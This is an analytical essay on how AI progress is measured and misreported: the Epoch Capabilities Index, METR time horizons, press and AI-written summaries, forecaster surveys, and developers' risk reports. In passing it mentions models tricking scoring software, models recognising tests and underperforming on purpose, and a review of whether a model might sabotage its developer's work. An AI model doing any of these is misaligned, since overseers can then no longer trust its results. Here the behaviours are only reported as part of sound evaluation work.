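C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which measures how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to the observed scores at once, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

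The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty (D) of 145.4, but their slopes (α) are 0.08 and 0.21. Solving the equation for C gives C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α. A score of 80% implies an ECI of about 163 on WeirdML and 152 on ARC-AGI. If a developer had inflated the score from 75% to 80%, the implied ECI would be 3.6 points too high on WeirdML and 1.4 too high on ARC-AGI, before the model's other scores reduced the error.

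A score's influence on the result is roughly proportional to α²p(1 − p) divided by the variance of the benchmark's noise. If the two benchmarks were equally noisy, an ARC-AGI score would count about seven times as much as a similar score on WeirdML. A score of 95% has only about a fifth of the influence of a score of 50% on the same benchmark, so benchmarks that have become too easy automatically get little weight.

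Epoch AI still has to choose benchmarks and adjust scores before fitting the index. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks: 13 that Epoch AI runs itself, 32 from outside leaderboards and 14 with scores from developers. (The index's overview page still lists 41.) Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. It also corrects for known errors in a benchmark. The main set of the old FrontierMath had an error rate of 43%, for example, so a score of 40% counts as 40 / 57, or 70%. When a model has several scores on one benchmark from different settings, Epoch AI keeps the highest. This suits an index of what models can do at their best, but it favors models tested in more settings.

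### Missing scores and the choice of tests

No model has been tested on every benchmark. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collects developers' scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, but these make up only 10.3% of the possible scores. Even for 14 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis reports, the figure is 64%.

A plain average would favor a developer that reported only easy tests. The ECI corrects for this by treating a high score on an easy test as evidence of only modest capability. It can also compare two models that share no tests, but only if enough other models link those tests. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, which uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, its scores can't be compared with the public ones because too few models link the two sets of benchmarks.

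The method doesn't correct for developers choosing the tests on which their model happens to do unusually well. Suppose a model takes eight tests, and the ECI values they imply vary around its true level with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer publishes only the best four, their average will be about 3.6 points too high, which is more than the 3-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 in October 2026. Epoch AI acknowledges the problem and counters it with its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report bad results as well as good ones. It also requires at least four scores per model. The developer-reported benchmarks in the index are mostly old ones such as MMLU, so any inflation in them would raise the early part of the trend and make progress since then look slower than it was.

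The choice of tests affects honest scores too. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* re-estimates each model's capability using only the tests in one field. Astra scored 170 in mathematics at launch, compared with 166 on the general index. An index with more mathematics would have put Astra further ahead of Fable 5.1. These field indices can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in programming, because Epoch AI scales both fields' indices to rise at the same pace as the general index.

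The values also change over time. Astra's score was 166 in September and 169 in October. According to Epoch AI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At the long-run pace of a doubling every seven months, a 3-point revision corresponds to about four months of progress.

### Counting one measurement several times

A forecaster finds a developer's score of 80 and an independent score of 72 for the same model on the same test. The independent score has an uncertainty (one standard error) of 3 points. The SPAR comparison of 194 pairs suggests lowering the developer's score by 5 points, to 75, with an uncertainty of 11.

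The usual way to combine them is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its uncertainty. The weights are 1/121 for the developer's score and 1/9 for the independent one, so the independent score counts more than 13 times as much:

(75/121 + 72/9) / (1/121 + 1/9) = 72.2

The uncertainty of the result is 1 / √(1/121 + 1/9), or 2.9 points.

Now suppose the forecaster found the 80 on three aggregators and treated it as three separate measurements, each with an uncertainty of 3. All four figures then get equal weight, so the estimate is (80 + 80 + 80 + 72) / 4 = 78, with an uncertainty of only 1.5. The estimate has risen by almost 6 points and looks twice as precise, although the forecaster has learned nothing new.

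| What the forecaster does with the developer's score | Result | Apparent uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects it to 75 ± 11, counts it once | 72.2 | 2.9 |
| Corrects it to 75 ± 11, counts it three times | 72.5 | 2.7 |
| Takes it as 80 ± 3, counts it once | 76.0 | 2.1 |
| Takes it as 80 ± 3, counts it three times | 78.0 | 1.5 |

Most of the error comes from trusting the developer's score too much. Counting the score three times adds only 0.3 points if its uncertainty is realistic, but 2 points if its uncertainty is too small. A forecaster who can't trace every copy to its origin can still avoid most of the error by giving self-reported scores a wide uncertainty.

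Double counting is harder to spot when an index contains the other evidence. The website *LLM Benchmark Results* combines four components, including the ECI and ARC-AGI-2. The ECI already includes ARC-AGI-2, so that test counts twice, although the site sensibly gives the ECI less weight for models whose ECI is uncertain. METR's time horizons are also an input to the ECI, so if both speed up, the second observation partly repeats the first. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the acceleration both showed in 2024 may come from a shared flaw in measurement. Citing both LMArena's ranking and a Polymarket price that depends on it creates the same problem of double counting.

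Lin and Lin added copies of existing benchmarks to their data to test how much repetition can distort a ranking. With equal weights, models moved an average of 1.95 places. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced the average to 0.63. This weighting can itself distort the ranking when developers report different subsets of a group of similar tests, so Lin and Lin recommend calculating the weights separately for each model.

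### The case for aggregation

Aggregators collect scores from many sources, so readers can see when another tester got a different score from the one in a launch post. The comparisons that measured how often developers and outsiders disagree all began with scores collected this way. Without aggregators, readers also couldn't easily tell that almost all results have only one reporter.

Aggregation also makes it possible to measure long trends, because an index can link the tests that were hard in 2023 to today's hardest ones through the models and tests in between. Using more benchmarks also helps when ranking models at a single date. Lin and Lin hid some benchmarks, ranked the models on the rest, and checked how well the ranking predicted the hidden results. The average rank correlation was 0.80 with a selection of ten benchmarks and 0.84 with all the available ones.

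Indices built from different tests agree well over a wide range of models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 between the ECI and its own index across 118 matched model versions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, repeated its analysis with Artificial Analysis' index and with arena ratings in place of the ECI, and two main results kept the same sign.

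Two indices with a correlation of 0.95 can still differ on individual models. Predicting one index from the other gives a typical error of √(1 − 0.95²), or 0.31 standard deviations. The best models gain about 1.16 standard deviations a year on the ECI, so the error equals roughly three months of progress. That hardly matters for a trend over three years, but many rival models are released less than three months apart.

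A straight-line rise in the ECI is good evidence that models keep getting better at tests, but weaker evidence that they are improving at a constant rate in any other sense. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But the equal steps come from the logistic formula, and a different formula would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares this to IQ, where 15 points needn't mean the same amount of intelligence at every level.

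### Level on the index, 17 points apart at work

In November 2026 Epoch AI published a comparison of its index, the ECI, with model performance on tasks from its own work. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level at the top of the ECI, but when Hong graded their output on these tasks, Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average and Astra met 65%.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The previous round, in October, had 11 tasks with one attempt at each. If the November round was similar and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the standard error of the average gap would be 25 / √11, or about 7.5 points. The true gap could then be anywhere from about 2 to 32 points. The two measures did not conflict in October, when GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both met 65% of the requirements and were 3 points apart on the ECI.

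There are good reasons to expect the two measures to diverge, though. Most benchmarks use tasks with clear instructions and easily graded answers. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that involve judgment. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart for one graphic despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style. In the November round, models tended to settle for their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with these habits can still do very well on the kind of test that makes up most of the ECI.

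*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), another test of professional work, put the same two models in the opposite order. It used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although Astra did badly at software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, whereas Hong's tasks come from a single research organisation. Neither result shows which model is better at work in general.

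## What press reports and summaries lose

Most people form their view of AI progress from news stories, or summaries of them, rather than from a database or an index. These usually have room for only one number and a few words of explanation. METR's time horizon is a good example of what these accounts leave out, because journalists often report it and METR has published both the full estimates and a list of common misreadings.

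### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to complete self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours has a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

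METR then runs each model six times on every task, looks for runs in which the model tricked the scoring software, and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task of length t, β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which p is 50%. For a model with a horizon of 289 minutes and an invented β of 0.6, the curve gives a 65% chance of success on tasks half that long and 86% on 36-minute tasks. The chance reaches 80% only on tasks of about 58 minutes or less.

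The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure and estimated the seven-month doubling time.

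### The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5

In January 2026 one of the paper's main authors published a note with METR on how to read a typical announcement. The example was Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% time horizon of around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is 11 times the bottom, a difference of about two years of progress at one doubling every seven months. The author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

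The interval comes from bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws random samples from the existing tasks and results and refits the curve to each sample. It accounts for chance in which tasks METR has, but not for the choice of curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and could double their 80% horizons.

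A week after the note, METR replaced the estimate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. The model was the same, but METR had increased its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to new testing software. The same revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

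The horizon measures the human labour that a model replaces. The first misreading on the note's list is that it measures how long the model can work alone, but a model that succeeds is usually much faster than a person. A five-hour horizon also doesn't cover every kind of five-hour job, because METR's tasks are mostly about software and research. When METR applied the same method to visual computer use, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. The author put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

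A manager also can't delegate every task shorter than the horizon. Some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, and METR would need about 300 very different tasks of each length to measure a horizon at 99% success. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take more human labour to fix. The people METR times are new to each task. Someone who already knows the project would often be faster, so a five-hour task on METR's scale may take that person much less than five hours.

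### What the retellings dropped

The success rate is the easiest detail to drop, and even careful writers omit it. The methodology section of Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the curve correctly, but the summary above it defines the horizon by "the longest task that the model can complete". The newsletter Understanding AI wrote that GPT-5 "was able to finish tasks that took humans 3 hours". Both wordings suggest that the model succeeds at any task below a certain length. The newsletter Natural 20 went further and wrote that Opus 4.5 could "reliably complete" tasks of more than five hours, which is wrong for a success rate of one in two.

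Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that a graph based on a 50% success rate "does not address reliable performance". This is a fair correction for readers who took the number as a measure of reliability. It is a weaker objection to the trend, because METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates.

Writers who want a general statement about AI tend to leave out the type of task. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says that the graph concerns software development, but then states that, according to METR, AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The doubling applies to the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time. On the invented curve above, doubling that length would raise the chance of success on a half-hour task from 88% to 93%, a modest improvement for someone who mostly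 gives the model half-hour jobs.

Press reports and summaries often omit the interval around an estimate. Natural 20 reported a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and added that the interval "stretches up to 98 hours", but did not give the lower end. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. Two days later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

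Errors also accumulate along chains of summaries. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), published on 20 November 2026, is an overview of METR's latest report "written from 2 articles on the same story". Both articles, one of which is *Media Monitor* (2026), are Newsroom America's own summaries of a single piece in MIT Technology Review. The overview is therefore three steps from METR and relies on only one piece of reporting. It gives neither the success rate nor an interval.

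It also states that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, although the original figure was seven. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats the error. The four-month figure probably comes from METR's January revision, which found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. The error matters to forecasters because Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, which looks like a steady pace compared with four months but is nearly twice as fast as the original seven.

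(METR can slip as well. Its revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and METR described progress as 20% more rapid. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, but that makes the pace 26% faster.)

The two reports also differ on tasks that need judgment. The summary line on Faisal's article states that no model cleared the bar on such work, but it omits an improvement that Newsroom America reports. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on that task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

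AI-written summaries contain stranger mistakes. One summary of the MIT Technology Review explainer *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* (Huckins, 2026) misidentifies METR as a research group at MIT, though it keeps the range of two to 20 hours. Another, AInauten's *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, wrongly describes the graph as a bar chart of how many "autonomous replication and hacking tasks" a model can solve.

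### Models near the top of the range

The error bars on METR's time horizons grow as models improve, because METR runs out of tasks that the models fail. Its suite in March 2026 had no task longer than 30 hours. If a model solves most of the long tasks, its estimated success rate falls to 50% at a length where METR has little or no data, and the horizon becomes an extrapolation. On 8 May 2026, along with its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A news story that gives a horizon above 16 hours to the nearest hour implies more precision than METR claims.

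The newest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". By then, METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal, citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure needs the same qualifications as the figure of 4 hours 49 minutes.

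For the strongest models, METR also relies on other evidence. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It based this mainly on one task, about training a small language model quickly, and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and in an interview. A headline beginning "METR finds" would omit that Anthropic could edit the summary after METR drafted it.

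Two outside analyses suggest that the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. It could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

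Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a tenfold increase in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI models than one from 30 minutes to five hours, because they find two-minute and 30-minute tasks nearly equally difficult. The METR author also considers the slope of the trend more important than any one model's horizon, but news stories usually lead with the newest model.

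Critics can also omit the conditions attached to a figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, it puts the best models' horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its own internal work. Naam converted the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index; METR never measured it, and it is well above the level at which METR says in its notice that measurements are unreliable. The exact ratio therefore deserves little trust. The claim that horizons are shorter on OpenAI's internal work is more credible, since OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

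### How often retelling distorts a finding

The best measurements of distortion come from health news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, BMJ, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the scientific papers they announced and the 668 news stories that followed. It counted a claim as exaggerated if it was stronger than the corresponding claim in the paper.

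| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated, if the release did | News stories that exaggerated, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

If every press release led to the same number of stories, around 70% of the stories with exaggerated advice or causal claims would have followed a release that exaggerated in the same way. For animal studies, the share would be over 80%. Most of the exaggeration was therefore in the press release before a journalist wrote about it.

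The study was observational, so it couldn't show that the press releases caused the exaggeration, because an exciting finding might tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine press offices. They suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the release was assigned this wording and 52% when it wasn't. But press offices often ignored the suggestions. Headlines matched the evidence in 60% of cases when the release actually used matching wording and 32% when it didn't, but this comparison isn't randomised. Cautious releases got as much coverage as the others.

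Part of this probably applies to AI. Developers write their own launch posts, as universities write their own press releases, and The Next Web's mismatched comparison of two ARC-AGI-3 scores came from OpenAI's table. Applying a test result to real jobs also resembles applying an animal result to humans. But the percentages don't carry over, because Sumner and colleagues could compare each release with a peer-reviewed paper, whereas an AI launch post may be the only account of a test. METR published its interval and its warnings, so the details missing from the time-horizon stories were lost later, more like the 10% to 18% of health stories that exaggerated when the press release did not.

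Research on press coverage of AI has looked more at who supplies the news than at whether it is accurate. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, found that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI concerned the industry's products and announcements. This suggests that developers' own wording has many chances to spread.

The evidence on AI-written summaries is more direct. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten language models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than the study supported, such as turning "the treatment worked in these patients" into "the treatment works". Three of the models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in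 summaries written by people. Asking the models for accuracy didn't help, and most still drew conclusions that were too broad.

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries grade about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and serious problems with sources in 31%. Both studies tested models more than a year old, so error rates may well be lower now. But dropping "half the time" from a sentence about time horizons is the kind of generalisation that Peters and Chin-Yee counted.

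### An old revenue figure in a survey of 421 forecasters

An outdated number can be as harmful as a distorted one, and the AI Digest survey can be used to estimate the harm. In the survey, 421 people forecast what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

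One survey question was about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The survey gave a current figure of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI component dated from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's about $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. The median forecast was $16 billion, which was $14.4 billion below the outcome of $30.4 billion.

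The median forecast implies growth by a factor of 3.4 (16 / 4.7). Epoch AI used a factor of 3 instead, because many forecasters wrote that they were extrapolating growth of two to three times a year.

| Growth assumed | Forecast from $6.4 billion | Increase over the $16 billion median | Share of the miss explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 times (implied by the median) | $21.8 billion | $5.8 billion | 40% |
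| 3 times (Epoch AI) | $19.2 billion | $3.2 billion | 22% |

Epoch AI's calculation probably understates the effect of the newer starting value. It raises the starting value but also lowers the growth factor, since tripling the old $4.7 billion would have given only $14.1 billion. With a factor of 3 in both cases, the newer starting value adds $5.1 billion, or 35% of the miss.

Because growth multiplies, it also makes sense to compare ratios. The outcome was 1.9 times the forecast. The old starting value accounts for a factor of 1.36 (6.4 / 4.7), and the underestimated growth for a factor of 1.40 (4.75 / 3.4). By this measure, the two errors were almost equally large. Epoch AI is right that the outdated figure explains only part of the error, but 22% understates its share.

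Of the 111 forecasters who gave a valid 80% interval for revenue, only 57.7% gave one that contained the true value.

In the same survey, forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high even though some forecasters started from an outdated, low figure. They were given a best score of 55%, although OpenAI's o3 had already reached 71.7%. The organisers updated the figure several weeks after the survey opened. The median forecast was 88%, but the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. Forecasters had expected developers to concentrate on the benchmark and scores to climb quickly towards its ceiling, and this optimism outweighed any downward effect of the old figure.

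| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

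The FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect, even though its starting value of 24% was OpenAI's own figure and Epoch AI measured the final score. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%, so progress over the year was about 22 points by Epoch AI's measurements, not the 17 that the table suggests. The forecasters' errors may have cancelled out by luck.

Epoch AI raised the result in the OSWorld row from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, but the appendix of the same document still refers to 66.3%. Anyone who quotes the appendix repeats the outdated figure.

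Even an accurate starting value can be out of date within weeks. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The latest model measured by then, Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards with an estimate of about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. If the November reports of a time horizon of one working week are right, the outcome is at or above Cotra's 80th percentile, although METR has changed its tasks since then.

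### What reporters do better

Reporters can uncover information that developers leave out of their launch posts and system cards. Forlini compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra launch post and showed that its figures had changed, and Heikkilä got LeCun to talk about the Llama 4 results.

Reporters also get comments from people who had no part in the test. Newsroom America's overview, despite its faults, repeats a comment that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave MIT Technology Review. Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Huckins also interviewed METR's own staff for the explainer. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, told Huckins that people were "reading too much into the graph", a remark Thompson later quoted.

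A news story can also state a measurement's limits more plainly than the primary source does. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) explains that METR's chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could displace or how likely an AI takeover is, and that its tasks cover only programming and AI research. METR gives the same information, but in a long FAQ that few readers of the chart will open.

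EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Journalists* gives reporters rules for using the database that Reuel and colleagues built. A reporter should name both the model and whoever ran the test, and say whether the score is the developer's own, what it measures and whether it is comparable with others. A blank in the database means that nobody reported a result, not that the model failed or scored zero. If the only score is the developer's, the reporter should write that the model has the highest self-reported score and that the database has no independent results, instead of calling the model the best.

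The guide also advises reporters to cite the evaluation, the organisation that reported it and the date of the database snapshot, rather than a launch post. EvalEval doesn't edit old snapshots, so the citation still leads to the same number if a company later changes its post.

The rules don't mention uncertainty, which time-horizon stories tend to leave out first. METR sometimes makes it hard to overlook. Its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave the range of 75 to 350 minutes first, followed by the estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes in brackets. A newspaper could do something similar for Opus 4.5: "METR estimated in January that the model succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though the true figure could be anywhere from three to 12 hours."

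## What first-hand documents leave out

Reading the original document recovers most of what a bad summary loses, but not what the developer never tested or chose to remove. This applies to both system cards and risk reports, in which a company argues that the dangers from its models are under control. Five kinds of omission are common, and they don't all bias a forecast in the same direction.

| Omission | Example | Likely effect on a forecast |
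|---|---|---|
| Tests that nobody ran | In 2025, all but a handful of developers had apparently never tested for dangerous capabilities | Too low, if readers take silence for inability |
| Unpublished results | Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for help with biological and cyber attacks, but gave no results | Too high for skills that sell a model, too low for alarming ones |
| Redacted results | Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from an outside assessment of its research speed | Either direction, with more uncertainty |
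| Unreleased models | Anthropic's staff have used models that the public never got | Too low for what the company can do |
| Weak elicitation | Anthropic got 0.21 from a model that had scored 0.51 for METR | Too low, though growth can look too fast |

Leaving test results unpublished can make a model look more or less capable than it is. A company may withhold a poor programming score because it is bad advertising, or a high score on a test of weapons knowledge because it may worry regulators.

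If progress is steady and a company's best unreleased model stays four months ahead of its best public one, a forecast of the company's abilities based on public scores will be four months late, whatever the growth rate. This doesn't affect forecasts of what customers can buy. If the lead is growing, public scores will also understate how fast the company is improving.

Elicitation means getting a model to do its best, for instance with better prompts and tools or more attempts. Anthropic scored an older Claude Sonnet model at 0.21 on part of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, while METR scored it at 0.51. Anthropic's score for the next Sonnet was 0.24, so the difference between the two testers was ten times the difference between the two models, though Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Outsiders who redid some of Meta's cybersecurity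 tests with better elicitation raised the success rate on one set from 5% to 100%. If testers get better at elicitation between two releases, a forecaster may credit the whole gain to the newer model.

### Results that don't support the conclusion

By 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all publishing test results as evidence that their models lacked certain dangerous capabilities. Critics said the reports mostly didn't support this claim, because the companies rarely explained how they got from the scores to the conclusion or what score would have led them to a different one.

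OpenAI reported four tests of o3 for biological risk, covering biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one test that OpenAI called the test close to saturation, and the model matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still placed o3 below its "high" risk threshold, which applies to models that can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, but said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to do this.

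OpenAI may have been right, since a model can know more than an expert and still be unable to get a novice through the practical work. But if harmless and dangerous models would both beat the experts, the scores have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and don't support either view. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 had a similar gap. It said the model did better than its predecessor on three simulated networks but didn't give the scores, and the predecessor had already broken into two of the three.

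Documents published in 2026 address part of this criticism. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation, capability thresholds, outside testing, and whether the model recognised tests and underperformed on purpose. Anthropic now lets METR see unpublished material and review Anthropic's arguments. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and found that the report mostly presented the evidence clearly.

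First-hand documents still often give weak support for their conclusions. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and development, and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. The report also relied on internal tests and monitoring that readers couldn't see.

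Companies resort to surveys partly because their tests have become too easy. In a LessWrong thread started by wunan, a quoted critic points out that all the AI research tests in one Anthropic system card were close to saturation. In the same card, heavy users reported a median speed-up of 2 times. A commenter doubted this figure because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Once tests are saturated, they can't rule out a dangerous capability, and an inflated survey isn't enough to establish that a model has one.

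### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at a developer's unpublished evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

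*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could decline requests for data, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

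METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this conclusion is mostly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Progress compared with the old rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own earlier figure, without the newest internal models | about 1.7 times |
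| METR's main analysis, with those models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Judgment of most of METR's team, using all the evidence | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

The first row comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but the later internal models made a lasting change look more likely.

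The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. These differences matter a lot to a forecaster, because a capability three years away at the old pace would take 28 months at 1.3 times that pace, 18 months at twice the pace and 12 months at three times.

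METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress were twice as fast as before, AI would have added 0.8 times the old rate, and progress without it would be 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. But Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

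In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that this is consistent with the company's overall pace of progress only doubling. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If methods normally account for half to two-thirds of progress, and computing power grows as before, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.

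Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two count equally and only labour speeds up, methods improve with the square root of labour, so labour must become 6 to 9 times as productive. Cotra uses a slightly wider range of 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find. The match with the polls is suggestive, but METR considered the polls very loose evidence, and a different split between labour and computing power would give a very different answer.

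### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether the findings depended on the missing parts. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

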